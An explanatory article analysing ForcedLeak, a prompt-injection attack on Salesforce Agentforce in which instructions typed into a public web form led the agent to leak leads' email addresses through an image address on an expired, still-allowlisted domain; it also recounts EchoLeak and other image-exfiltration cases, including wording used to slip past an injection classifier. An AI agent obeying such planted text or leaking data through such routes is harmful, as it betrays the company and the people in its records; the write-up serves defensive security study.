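# ForcedLeak: how a web form and an expired domain exposed Salesforce Agentforce data

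## What ForcedLeak was and the background needed to follow it

ForcedLeak is an attack on Agentforce, the platform on which customers of the software company Salesforce build AI agents. An outsider writes instructions for a company's AI agent into a public contact form on the company's website. The text sits in the company's customer database until an employee asks the agent about that contact. The agent then collects email addresses from the database and puts them into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser fetches the image, the email addresses are sent to a server that the outsider controls. The security firm Noma Security built and tested the attack, reported it to Salesforce in July 2025 and described it that September in the post *ForcedLeak* (2025).

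### Leads and the public web form

Salesforce's best-known product is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database in which a company keeps records of its customers, prospects and deals. A lead is a CRM record of a possible customer. In its guide to managing leads, Salesforce (2023) says that sales staff usually decide whether the person is worth pursuing and, if so, convert the lead into an account, a contact and perhaps an "opportunity", its word for a possible sale.

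Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature creates these records from a form on a company's website. An administrator picks the form's fields, Salesforce generates the HTML, and the company's webmaster pastes it into a public page. Each submission automatically becomes a lead, which the company's rules assign to a salesperson or a shared queue. Mariel Domingo's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating Web-to-Lead Forms in Salesforce* gives the limit as 500 leads in 24 hours, with any excess held until the next day. The form doesn't accept attachments, so visitors can send only text.

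Domingo also warns administrators to expect spam and recommends reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. Salesforce has required it by default in accounts created after its Winter '19 release. reCAPTCHA is a sensible defense against bulk spam, but it doesn't stop a person from submitting one harmful message by hand.

The 2023 guide also describes two other relevant settings. In one, an administrator can name an employee whom Salesforce will list as the creator of every lead from the form. That employee must have permission to modify all data, so a record written entirely by a stranger can carry the name of a highly trusted employee. Noma's attack did not depend on this. The other setting controls who can read leads. Some companies let every user view every lead, while others restrict each lead to administrators, its owner and the owner's managers. If an agent works within the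 permissions of the employee using it, the same attack would reach far more records in a company where every user can view every lead.

### How Agentforce answers an employee

An agent, in Salesforce's usage, is software that relies on a large language model (LLM) to decide what to do next, where older software followed rules that a programmer had written out. Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* covers the way of building agents that was current when Noma ran its test; Salesforce brought out a new one in December 2025. Under the older design a request goes through roughly these steps:

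1. The employee types a message, and the software sorts it under a "topic", meaning a job that an administrator has defined for the agent. (Salesforce began to call topics "subagents" in April 2026.)
2. The software assembles a prompt, which is one continuous text. It contains the topic's written instructions, the actions open to the agent, the employee's message and, typically, the last six turns of the conversation.
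3. The model receives the prompt and picks the next step, which might be to run an action or to ask the employee for more information.
4. Before an answer goes out, the agent checks it against the topic's instructions and tries again if it fails.

Records enter this process through actions. Salesforce's *Exercise 3*, part of a workshop for developers, has the reader add ready-made actions such as Query Records, Summarize Record and Draft or Revise Email to a hotel's customer service agent. The agent runs Query Records when the user asks whether any high-priority cases are open, Summarize Record when the user asks for a summary of the first case, and Draft or Revise Email when the user asks it to write to the guest. After each action, the agent assesses the result and decides whether it needs another, until it has dealt with the request.

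For a language model to assess a result, the text of that result must be added to its input. So when an employee asks about a lead, the model's input contains the company's instructions to its agent, the employee's question, and whatever the visitor typed into the form. The product normally works this way. Salesforce's *Maximize Sales Performance with Einstein Copilot Actions*, a training unit for sales staff, includes leads among the records that an agent can summarise. The employee's request in Noma's test (check this lead, answer the questions in it, draft an email) would have fit in the hotel exercise.

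### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), explains the weakness this arrangement creates. Language models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are following. A model asked to summarise a web page may carry out a command written on the page.

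Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this, after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form and a carelessly written program runs them. Both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and its data to the database separately, but a model that takes in one stream of text has no such separation.

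Noma distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives malicious instructions directly to the AI system. In indirect prompt injection, the form ForcedLeak used, the attacker plants the instructions in data that the system later processes while working for someone else.

The distinction matters because it determines whose access the attacker uses. A visitor who tricks a public chatbot can get only what that chatbot can reach, which should be little in a well-run company. If an employee's agent reads the visitor's text instead, the attacker can use access meant for the employee. He needs no account or password and never interacts with the agent directly. He also doesn't need to be present during the attack, because the text stays in the record until somebody asks about it. However, he has to wait for that question and can't choose how the employee will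 phrase it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* quotes Andy Bennett, the security chief at Apollo Information Systems, describing indirect prompt injection as "basically cross-site scripting". The comparison is useful because ForcedLeak works like stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker leaves code in, say, a website comment, and the code runs in the browser of the next person who opens the page. In both attacks, the harm comes later, when an innocent person triggers what the attacker planted. Bennett's own explanation, that the AI is tricked in place of a database, fits SQL injection instead.

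Prompt injection also differs from what Willison calls jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to produce output its maker has forbidden. He complains that developers confuse the two and conclude that prompt injection is an embarrassment for the model maker and not their problem. ForcedLeak would have harmed the company that deployed the agent and the people in its database, even though the model produced nothing offensive.

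A planted instruction does not work every time, because models can respond differently on each run. Salesforce's guide warns builders that the instructions they write for an agent are "non-deterministic" and no substitute for rules in code, and an attacker's instructions are also non-deterministic. But submitting a form takes almost no effort, so an attacker can try many times, and a defence that fails occasionally still lets data out.

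### The lethal trifecta

An agent that reads a malicious instruction is not necessarily dangerous. If it has nothing confidential to hand over, or no way of handing it over, a thief gets nothing. Willison's post, which appeared six weeks before Noma reported ForcedLeak, names the combination that does make theft possible, and calls it the "lethal trifecta". An agent has it when it combines:

- access to private data;
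- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

With Web-to-Lead switched on, Agentforce met the first condition through the CRM and the second through the form's Description field, where Noma put its instructions. It is hard to see how a company could give up either feature and still have an agent that handles incoming enquiries.

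The third condition is less obvious, because the data in Noma's test left through an image link rather than an email or a file upload. The agent wrote an answer that referenced an image, with the stolen email addresses added to the end of the image's web address. A browser that displays such an answer requests the image, and the request sends the full address to the image's server, where the owner can read it in the log. The Hacker News describes the data as leaving "in the form of a PNG image", which is misleading because the data was in the image's address. Salesforce had tried to prevent this by limiting the domains from which a browser could load images, but one domain on its list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

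Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, a note written the day after Noma's announcement, called the attack a "classic lethal trifecta image exfiltration bug". "Classic" is fair, because his June post lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had already shown thefts of this general type, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Slack, which Salesforce owns, in August 2024. Itay Ravia, the head of another research team, Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, an attack his team had found in Microsoft's products.

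Willison observes that vendors almost always respond to such reports by blocking the route through which data leaves, while the model remains as susceptible to planted instructions as before. Salesforce did the same, mainly by enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of approved web addresses, on its agents' output.

### From report to publication

The main dates, all in 2025, are these:

- **28 July:** Noma reports the flaw to Salesforce.
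- **31 July:** Salesforce acknowledges the report. Noma remarks that Salesforce does not give timelines for its fixes.
- **8 September:** Salesforce now enforces Trusted URLs for Agentforce and its related Einstein AI products.
- **25 September:** Noma publishes its account, with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

Noma's timeline has no entries between 31 July and 25 September. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had the enforcement in place by 8 September and had also taken back the lapsed domain. The fix came six weeks after Noma reported the flaw. When the details became public two and a half weeks later, the route Noma had used was already closed.

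Meanwhile, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* for 14 and 25 August that several ready-made Agentforce actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password, would need a person's confirmation before running, citing the risk of prompt injection. Neither notice mentions Noma, so it is unclear whether its report prompted them. The same list has no entry for ForcedLeak.

### Noma Security

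Noma sells security for AI agents, so it had a commercial interest in the story, and its post ends by inviting readers to contact the company for help with threats of this kind. Niv Braun and Alon Tron founded Noma in 2023, according to Globes' *AI and agent security co Noma raises $100m*, and it came out of stealth in November 2024. SiliconANGLE's *AI security startup Noma Security closes $100M funding round* (2025) reported its latest investment on 31 July 2025, the day Salesforce acknowledged the ForcedLeak report. Sasi Levi led the research at Noma Labs, the company's vulnerability research arm.

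This is common in the security business and is no reason to doubt the finding. Noma published the text it had planted and the list of image sources that let the data out, and Salesforce told reporters that it knew of the vulnerability and had released patches. Noma's larger claims deserve more caution. It calls ForcedLeak "an entirely new attack surface", which is hard to reconcile with Willison's list of earlier cases. It also says sales pipelines and internal communications were at risk, but its published demonstration targeted the email addresses of leads.

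### The other Salesforce data thefts of 2025

ForcedLeak is easy to confuse with the actual thefts of Salesforce customers' data that took place the same year. In one series of thefts, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to grant access to their company's Salesforce data. In another, intruders got in through Drift, a Salesloft chat application that many businesses had connected to their CRM. Salesforce disabled its connection to Drift on 27 August and to all other Salesloft integrations the next day. It said the problem "did not stem from a vulnerability within the core Salesforce platform".

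Neither series used ForcedLeak. The callers exploited people, and the Drift intruders exploited a connection to another firm's product, so neither had to plant instructions for an AI agent. In ForcedLeak, Salesforce's own agent platform and list of approved domains failed, but the failure is known only from a test. Noma enabled Web-to-Lead in order to run the attack, and neither its post nor Salesforce's statement mentions a customer who lost data this way. Some headlines, such as SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, suggest that a theft took place, but the SecurityWeek article says only that the technique "could have been used" for one.

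On 2 October, a week after Noma's post, Salesforce published a notice acknowledging new threats from extortionists. The company's investigation connected the threats to "past or unsubstantiated incidents", and the notice does not mention Agentforce.

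## How text in a lead form became an instruction

The first three phases of Noma's research dealt with getting the agent to follow planted text. The researchers checked whether the agent would stray from CRM work, looked for a form field that could hold their instructions, and wrote an employee request that would lead the agent to that field. Trade press accounts, including Martin's *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (2025) and Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, follow Noma's post closely, so outsiders have only Noma's account of the details of the test.

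### The colour question

Noma first asked Agentforce what colour you get by mixing red and yellow, and the agent answered "Orange". Noma took this as a sign of "insufficient context boundaries", meaning that the agent would handle requests unrelated to Salesforce data and that an attacker could exploit this.

An agent's willingness to answer its user's idle question is weak evidence that it is vulnerable to prompt injection, because the agent is doing what its user wants. In a prompt injection, the agent follows instructions from someone else. An agent that refuses to discuss anything except sales might still follow planted instructions, because they can concern sales too. The most damaging line in Noma's payload asked for the email addresses of leads, which are central to a CRM agent's job.

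The way Agentforce decides what is on topic also counts against Noma's reading. Kharrat and van Leuken, two product managers at Salesforce, explain that the software chooses a topic by comparing the user's latest message with the description of each topic. A message that fits none of them goes to a hidden "Off Topic" category, which has no actions, so the agent can't look up any records. In ForcedLeak, the latest message was the employee's ordinary request about a lead. The planted text arrived in the result of an action, after the software had chosen the topic. Even a much stricter filter when choosing the topic would have let the employee's request through.

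The software checks the answer again before sending it. According to Kharrat and van Leuken, it checks whether the answer is based on accurate information from actions or instructions, and whether it stays within the topic. A correct list of leads' email addresses could pass both checks. Salesforce's training unit *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns* describes topic classification as a way to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), a more modest goal than stopping an attacker.

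The colour question may also have helped Noma check whether the agent was following text in the record. The question appears again in the payload, and the employee in the test never asked about colours. If the agent's reply included the word "orange", the researchers would know that it had taken a question from the record. Noma doesn't give this reason, but the technique is common in this kind of testing.

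### Finding a field with enough room

Noma then compared the fields of the Web-to-Lead form. First Name and Company each accept up to 40 characters, and Last Name and Email each accept up to 80. Noma rated all four "too limited". It considered the Description field ideal because its 42,000-character limit leaves room for multi-step instructions. Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) describes the use of this field as an evolution of older attacks through similar fields.

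The Description field's 42,000-character limit mattered less than its size suggests. The payload that Noma published is only about 400 characters long, roughly one percent of that limit. Noma was right to pass over the four short fields, which hold 240 characters between them, too few for the payload even if it were split up. But a company that shortened its Description field to, say, 1,000 characters would have inconvenienced some real customers without blocking the payload. To block it by length alone, the company would have had to limit the field to less than a short paragraph.

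The Description field also suits an attacker because a company expects strangers to write sentences in it. A list of questions there looks like an enquiry, though it would look odd in the Company field.

### The payload

Noma's text has four numbered items:

1. A question about how many leads the company has.
2. The question about red and yellow.
3. A question about the leads' email addresses, with a request to write any spaces in the code that web addresses use for them.
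4. A request to end the message with a preview image, together with a line of HTML for displaying one. The image's address is on the domain that Noma had bought, and it finishes with a placeholder for the answer to item 3.

The first two items are harmless. Noma doesn't explain why it included them, but they make the list look more like something a curious customer would send, and item 1 gives the agent a reason to look through the lead records. The HTML in item 4 labels the image as a customer logo.

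The model, rather than a conventional program, filled in that placeholder, and it had to infer that the email addresses belonged there. Item 3 also contains the wrong word, "decode", for an operation that encodes spaces. An SQL injection with a comparable mistake would probably have failed. Language models are good at guessing what a writer meant, which helps attackers as much as it helps employees.

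Anyone who read the record's Description field would have seen the payload, which was four questions and a line of HTML. Noma therefore advises companies to search their existing leads for unusual instructions or formatting. But employees often ask an agent to handle a lead so that they don't have to read the record themselves.

### What the employee asked for

In its third phase, Noma wrote the employee's side of the conversation, a request for the agent to check the lead named "Alice Bob", respond to the lead's questions, make sure it answered them, and draft an email to the lead with the results. Noma calls this the "Final Optimized Prompt", which suggests that there were earlier versions, but it has not published them.

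Other accounts describe this step more loosely. Hackread says the employee asks "a normal question" about the lead's data, and Willison writes that the user "asks the AI about that lead". Both descriptions would include a request for the lead's phone number, for example, but Noma gives no evidence that this would have triggered the attack.

The employee's wording matters because the payload was a list of questions and the employee twice told the agent to answer them. For the first three items, the agent was at least partly doing what its user had asked. If the employee had asked for a summary instead, the agent might have only reported that the lead had four questions. It might still have answered them, since researchers have seen models carry out commands in text they were only supposed to summarise. Noma could have settled this by running the same record with a request for a summary, but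 published no such comparison.

The request Noma describes is realistic, because people fill in contact forms to ask questions and salespeople are expected to answer them. An attacker can't choose the employee's words, but he can write a message that an employee would naturally ask Agentforce to answer. Noma therefore seems right to list predictable employee queries among the four weaknesses behind the attack.

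The requested email draft would go to whatever address the visitor had typed into the form. If the draft contained the answers to all the questions and the employee sent it without reading it, the attacker would have received the addresses without needing the image. The image was better for the attacker because the data left as soon as the reply appeared on screen.

### Noma's argument about data and instructions

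Noma says that the agent carried out the planted text "as if they were part of its original prompt". Its explanation for this comes down to an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model receives the employee's request and the lead's record as one text.
2. Nothing in that text reliably marks who is entitled to give orders.
3. So the model can follow orders that a stranger wrote in the record.

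According to Salesforce documentation by Kharrat and van Leuken, the conversation history sent to the model includes the actions the agent has already run and what they returned. If an action returns a lead's Description, the visitor's text is in the history when the model chooses its next step. The documentation describes the product in 2026, and Noma didn't publish the full prompt from its test, so the prompt's exact layout in July 2025 is unknown. But it is hard to see how the agent could have answered the questions in the record without receiving them.

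The second premise is true only with the word "reliably" in it. Developers can label the parts of a prompt and train models to give some instructions priority over others, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy, so models don't process a prompt as one undifferentiated block. The labels influence the model but don't guarantee that it will follow them, and whether they work in a particular case depends on the model and the wording. Noma therefore puts the point too strongly when it describes the model as a "straightforward execution engine" that "lacked the ability" to tell legitimate data from malicious instructions.

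Noma's test is also ambiguous evidence for this premise. The model could have correctly identified the Description field as a stranger's text and still answered the questions in it, because its user had told it to. Its fault would then be failing to judge what a company may tell a stranger, rather than confusing data with instructions. Better labels would help with confusion, but they would do little to fix that failure of judgment.

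Item 4 of the payload, a command about how to lay out the agent's reply, is the best reason to think that confusion played a part. The employee had asked for answers and a draft email. Nothing in that request called for a picture from an unfamiliar address, but the agent added one. The employee's wording justifies item 4 less than any of the other three items, and the data could not have left through the image without that command. The agent might still have treated the picture as part of what the lead wanted, which is difficult to rule out with only one request tested.

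Noma reports a successful attack, which is enough to show that the model can follow instructions placed in a lead form. It doesn't show that Agentforce would have followed every such instruction, or even most of them.

### Whose permissions the agent used

In an ordinary permission failure, a system shows someone a record they aren't allowed to see. For example, a salesperson might change a number in a web address and see a colleague's private accounts. The remedy is to correct the access rules or enforce them properly.

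This doesn't seem to be what happened in ForcedLeak. Salesforce (2025) states in its implementation guide for employee-facing agents that an agent used within Salesforce "runs in the context of the currently logged-in Salesforce user". Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees* gives the example of a manager and an employee who use the same agent and each see only the data their role permits. Noma doesn't name the type of agent it tested, but it describes an internal employee making the request, which fits this arrangement. If the employee had typed "list the email addresses of our leads", the agent would have been right to produce them.

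The agent read data that it was allowed to read, for a person who was allowed to see it. It then leaked the data by putting it into an image address that an outsider had chosen. Ordinary access rules don't prevent this, because they control who can read a record, not where its contents go afterward. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them.

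The same Salesforce training page concludes from these inherited permissions that an employee agent "won't violate security and trust boundaries". ForcedLeak is a counterexample. Noma's Sasi Levi explains why in CTech's *Noma*, an interview in which he discusses a later attack on agents in the code-hosting site GitHub. He says an attacker who never gets permission to open a private system can still reach it through an agent that has permission, if he can influence that agent.

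The attack doesn't break permissions, but stricter ones are still worth having because they limit how many addresses an agent can leak.

### An agent that can read only one lead

If a company went further and gave its agent access only to the lead on the employee's screen, Noma's payload would still be in the record, and the agent might still follow it. But the answer to item 3, sent to the attacker's $5 domain, would contain only the email address he had typed into the form.

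The restriction would not make such an agent completely safe. After a visitor submits a form, staff add to the record, including notes about calls, an estimate of the deal's value, and perhaps a frank remark about the customer. An attacker could write a payload to extract these additions instead, and a competitor posing as a customer might find them interesting. Still, the attacker would get only what the company had written about one enquiry, and would have to submit a new form and wait for a new employee request each time.

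Such an agent takes some work to build, because Salesforce permissions apply mainly to users and kinds of data. Salesforce advises companies to restrict any field that an agent doesn't need to see and to remove access to objects (its word for kinds of record) outside the agent's scope. This is good advice, but it is too coarse for this case, because an agent without access to leads can't help with them, while an agent with access can read every lead that the employee can.

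The company would have to set the limit in the agent's actions instead. It could replace the general action for querying records with one that accepts the current lead's identifier and returns only that lead. Salesforce's implementation guide describes a roughly similar narrow agent, built by a fictional medical device maker called Makana. The agent has one topic and three actions, which create a sales opportunity, recommend colleagues who could help with the sale, and create follow-up tasks. Makana also removes the general topic for frequently asked questions that comes with the template. None of the three actions would let the agent collect leads' addresses, whatever instructions a web form contained.

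Narrowing the agent this way removes much of what makes it attractive to employees. A salesperson could no longer ask it which leads had gone quiet this month, or whether another person from the same company had already been in touch. A company could run two agents, a narrow one for messages from strangers and a broad one for questions about the pipeline, but the broad one would have to avoid the Description field and any other field that strangers can fill in. Makana's guide recommends starting with the smallest useful job because this makes the project easier to manage and its risks easier to control. It doesn't give prompt injection as a reason.

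### What Noma did not report

Noma published a payload, a request and a description of the result. It did not say how many times it ran the attack, how often the attack succeeded or which model was behind the agent. Kharrat and van Leuken write that builders can now choose between a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but this doesn't establish which one Noma's test agent used in July 2025. Noma also didn't describe the agent's topics, actions and instructions, although the agent must have been able to query leads in general.

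The lack of a success rate does little to weaken the claim that Agentforce was vulnerable, since Salesforce accepted the report and changed its product. But without one, readers can't tell how likely the attack was to work against a particular company, or whether a newer model would have done better. An attack that succeeds nine times in ten is a different problem from one that succeeds once in 200 attempts, even if a patient attacker could use either.

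### What Salesforce's own benchmark adds

The nearest published figures come from Salesforce's research division, which had tested how models handle confidential CRM data two months before Noma's report. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) built two artificial companies inside Salesforce, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, with about 84,000 invented records between them. They had nine language models work as agents there. Most of the 4,280 test queries were business tasks, but 480 were requests for information the agent should withhold: other customers' personal details, internal performance figures, and confidential company knowledge.

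A second model, GPT-4o, judged whether each agent had clearly refused. With the standard prompt, the agents almost never did. The researchers then added explicit rules saying that the agent must decline such requests. These are some of the results for single questions in the business-to-business company:

| Model | Refusals, standard prompt | Refusals, with rules | Task success, standard prompt | Task success, with rules |
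|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the rules improve confidentiality but make the models less useful for work. This is true of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-4o-mini was just as useful with the rules, and Llama 4 Maverick was slightly more useful. The rules were generally less effective in longer conversations, where the best refusal rate fell to 47.9%.

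In these figures, the judge counted anything short of a clear refusal as a failure, so an agent that tried to answer and found nothing was marked the same as one that handed over a customer's phone number. The standard prompt told the agents they were dealing with a customer, but not which data was confidential. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers ran them outside Agentforce with their own prompts.

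In the benchmark, a simulated customer asked for the data openly and nobody planted instructions in a record, so it does not test prompt injection. It is relevant mainly to item 3 of Noma's payload, which requested other people's email addresses. Such requests fall into the benchmark's first category, and models of that period rarely objected to them unless told to. The agent Noma tested apparently didn't object either.

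A rule like the ones in the benchmark would be hard to apply to Noma's case. A company can tell its customer service agent never to reveal one customer's address to another, but it can't forbid a salesperson's agent to reveal leads' addresses, because the salesperson needs them every day. The rule would have to let the agent give the addresses to the employee but not in answer to a lead's question, and in Noma's test it was the employee who told the agent to answer the lead's questions.

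## How an expired domain stayed trusted

By the end of the third phase of its research, Noma had gotten an agent to write leads' email addresses into its reply to an employee. Only the employee would see that reply, so in the fourth phase the researchers looked for a way to send the addresses to a server outside the company. Salesforce's content security policy (CSP) should have prevented this, but the data got out even though the policy's rules were enforced correctly.

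### The browser's list of image sources

When a browser opens a page, the website's server can send a CSP with it, which lists where the page may load scripts, fonts, images and other content from. The img-src ("image source") part covers images, and the browser refuses to request an image from a domain that isn't listed there. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the World Wide Web Consortium's current draft of the standard, places this check before the request goes out. The order matters in ForcedLeak because the request itself carries the stolen data.

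Salesforce's server sets the policy, and the employee's browser enforces it. The agent can put any image address into its answer, but the browser checks the policy before requesting the image. The image rule therefore doesn't protect a company if an employee clicks a link in the answer or if an agent opens a web address by itself.

W3C recommends CSP as a backup in case developers fail to keep hostile content out of a page, and warns them not to treat it as their first defence. In Noma's test, the agent had already copied a stranger's HTML into its answer, so CSP was the only defence left.

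The image rule that Noma published has 22 domain entries. Twelve have "slack" in their names, seven appear to be Salesforce's own, and three belong to other companies. Most are wildcards, which begin with an asterisk and a dot. To test a wildcard, the browser removes the asterisk and checks whether the requested name ends with the rest. The entry *.my-salesforce-cms.com therefore approves every name ending in .my-salesforce-cms.com, but not my-salesforce-cms.com itself, which lacks the leading dot. This is why the list has separate entries for slack-imgs.com and *.slack-imgs.com, and presumably why Noma put its image at cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com. The restriction didn't hinder Noma, since the holder of a domain can create any number of names under it.

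An entry can also specify a protocol, a port or a folder, but not the query string, which is the part of an address after a question mark. Documentation from the vendor CentralCSP confirms that browsers ignore the query string when they compare an address with the list. Websites normally use it for things like search terms and page numbers, but Noma's payload used it for email addresses. No CSP entry can allow an image while blocking the same image with data in its query string.

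### From the agent's answer to the attacker's log

Once the agent had followed the planted text, the rest took place between the employee's browser and Noma's server:

1. The agent's answer appears on the employee's page. It ends with an image tag, and the model has filled in the tag's address with the leads' email addresses.
2. The browser takes the name cdn.my-salesforce-cms.com from the tag and compares it with the img-src list. The wildcard entry matches.
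3. The browser looks up which server answers to that name (a lookup that can itself carry data out). Noma holds the domain, so Noma decides the answer, and it points the name to its own server.
4. The browser asks that server for the image. With invented addresses, the request would begin with something like `GET /c.png?n=ana@example.com,ben@example.org`.
5. The server records the request in its log.

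Noma ran the server on Lightsail, an Amazon hosting service, and set it to extract the values from each address and alert the researchers as requests came in. The data has been stolen by step 5, even if the server never replies.

If there was a PNG image, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, it would have travelled from the attacker's server to the employee. Noma doesn't say whether its server sent one. If it didn't, the employee would probably have seen a broken image labelled "Customer Logo". The stolen data went the other way, in the web address that the browser requested, so a security tool that searches outgoing files would find no file to search. A tool that examines requested web addresses would find the email addresses in plain text, provided it could see inside the encrypted connection.

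### How much one image address can carry

Noma does not report how many email addresses it extracted, but a rough calculation gives an idea of what is possible. Suppose that an email address and the comma after it take up 25 characters on average, and that the receiving server accepts a request line of 8 KB, a typical limit. Then:

8,192 characters ÷ 25 characters per address ≈ 328 addresses

After subtracting the fixed parts of the line, one request could carry roughly 300 addresses. Both inputs to this estimate are assumptions, and the attacker, who runs the server, can raise the 8 KB limit. The number of records the agent's query returns and the length of string the model will copy without mistakes are probably tighter limits. An attacker could partly get around these by requesting several images or submitting several leads.

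A later attack suggests such quantities are realistic. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a report by the security firm PromptArmor, describes how a single response from an AI email assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

### The owner changed and the list stayed the same

Salesforce presumably controlled my-salesforce-cms.com when it added the domain to its policy's allowlist, judging by the name and the entries around it, though Noma doesn't say what Salesforce used it for. A domain's holder registers it for a fixed period, and if the holder stops renewing, the name eventually goes back on sale. That happened to this domain, and Noma registered it for $5. Because the allowlist identified the domain only by name, browsers that applied Salesforce's policy correctly would from then on approve Noma's server.

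Encryption wouldn't have exposed the change of ownership. The organisations that issue certificates for encrypted connections give them to whoever controls the domain, so a new owner can get a valid one and the browser shows no warning.

Salesforce had already considered a closely related problem with scripts. *Write Content Security Policy-Compatible Code*, its training unit for developers, explains that Salesforce will not run JavaScript from an outside address, even one a customer has approved, because "URLs only reference locations" and whoever maintains the script could tamper with it after the approval. Customers can, however, add outside addresses to the image rule.

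This division is reasonable if the danger lies in what the page loads, because a hostile script can take over a page while a hostile image can do very little. In ForcedLeak the danger was in the outgoing request, which an image can trigger about as well as a script can.

The same unit describes Salesforce's policies as "carefully audited". They may well have been, but a person reading the list would have seen a name that looked like Salesforce's and moved on. To catch the lapse, someone had to check who held each domain and keep checking after the audit. Salesforce also seems to have added entries to the list more often than it removed them. The list includes *.vf.force.com, which *.force.com already covers, and four Slack names ending in "-dev.com" that look like leftovers from development systems. These entries aren't dangerous in themselves, but someone has to remember to renew every extra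 domain.

Noma doesn't say when the registration lapsed or whether anyone else held the domain before Noma did, so it is unclear how long the opening existed before July 2025.

According to Noma, Salesforce has since "re-secured" the domain. Noma had registered it and presumably transferred it to Salesforce, though its post doesn't describe this. Willison adds that Salesforce audited and corrected its CSP header. Regaining the domain keeps it away from other buyers for as long as Salesforce renews it. Once the domain is removed from the header, its ownership no longer matters to that policy. Doing both makes sense because a company of Salesforce's size may have other pages whose policies still list the domain.

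### Whether the attack needed the lapsed domain

Noma calls discovering the lapsed domain a "critical success factor" and says that without bypassing the CSP, exfiltration "would have been impossible". If that claim is about this particular domain, the list Noma published suggests otherwise.

Two of the 22 entries are *.amazonaws.com and *.cloudinary.com. Amazon gives customers of its storage and web services addresses ending in amazonaws.com. An attacker could have opened an Amazon account, set up a service that records every request, and put its address into the payload. Under the matching rule in the W3C draft, the browser would have approved the request, and the attacker would not have needed to buy a domain. Cloudinary also hosts its customers' images under its own domain, though it is less clear whether a customer could read the full address of each request.

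There are no reports of Noma or anyone else trying this against Agentforce, so it remains an inference from the published list. Salesforce may have had another filter that would have blocked an Amazon address, but Noma doesn't mention one, and whatever filtering was in place let through an image from a server Noma controlled.

Willison describes a close precedent from 2023, when the researcher Kai Greshake and PromptArmor attacked Writer.com, an AI writing service that could read a company's private documents. Writer's policy allowed images from *.cloudfront.net, which belongs to Amazon's network for delivering web content. The researchers hosted an image there and hid an instruction in a web page that told the assistant to add text from the user's documents to the image's address. Writer first replied that it did not consider this a security issue, but the route appeared to be closed about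 two weeks later.

An attacker might not have needed an image either. Besides the draft email, the agent could have written a link for the employee to click. Both routes depend on the employee being careless, but they make "impossible" too strong.

Noma may have meant only that the image route needed some way past the policy and that the lapsed domain was the one it found, which is correct. The domain also suited a demonstration, because an address that looks like Salesforce's attracts less suspicion than a random Amazon one, and an expired registration is plainly the vendor's oversight. But if the inference about Amazon is right, buying back the domain would have closed only one of at least two routes. In that case, the check on addresses in the agent's output that Salesforce introduced in September was much more important than recovering the domain.

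### Trusted services that anyone can use

The Amazon route differs from the lapsed domain because Amazon owns amazonaws.com and is unlikely to lose it. The weakness is that Amazon's business requires it to let strangers run services on that domain. Salesforce would not have found this weakness by checking the registration of every domain on its list, even daily.

Such services are the more common way around an image rule. On his page of posts about CSP, Willison has collected five attacks in which an AI product leaked data through an image despite such a rule, and only ForcedLeak involved a change of owner:

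| Product | Willison's post | Approved domain | What the researchers used there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | November 2023 | *.google.com | A small program on Google's Apps Script service |
| Writer.com | December 2023 | *.cloudfront.net | An image on Amazon's delivery network |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | June 2025 | *.teams.microsoft.com | A Teams address that fetches other addresses |
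| Salesforce Agentforce (ForcedLeak) | September 2025 | *.my-salesforce-cms.com | Their own server, after buying the domain |
| Superhuman Mail | January 2026 | docs.google.com | A Google form |

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats and adding what it finds to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team at Aim Labs stole data from Copilot by sending one email.

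The email had to get past a classifier that looks for prompt injections, so Ravia's team wrote the instructions as if they were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Copilot also had to find the email when an employee asked about something else, so the team divided it into many sections, each with a heading such as a guide to HR questions or leaves of absence, and repeated the instructions under every heading. The instructions told the model to add the most sensitive information in its context to an image's address. They also told the "recipient" not to mention the email, so that Copilot wouldn't cite it as a source.

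Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but it missed those that gave the address on a separate line and referred to it by a label. The browser then tried to load the image, but Microsoft's CSP blocked it because the attacker's domain wasn't on its list of allowed domains.

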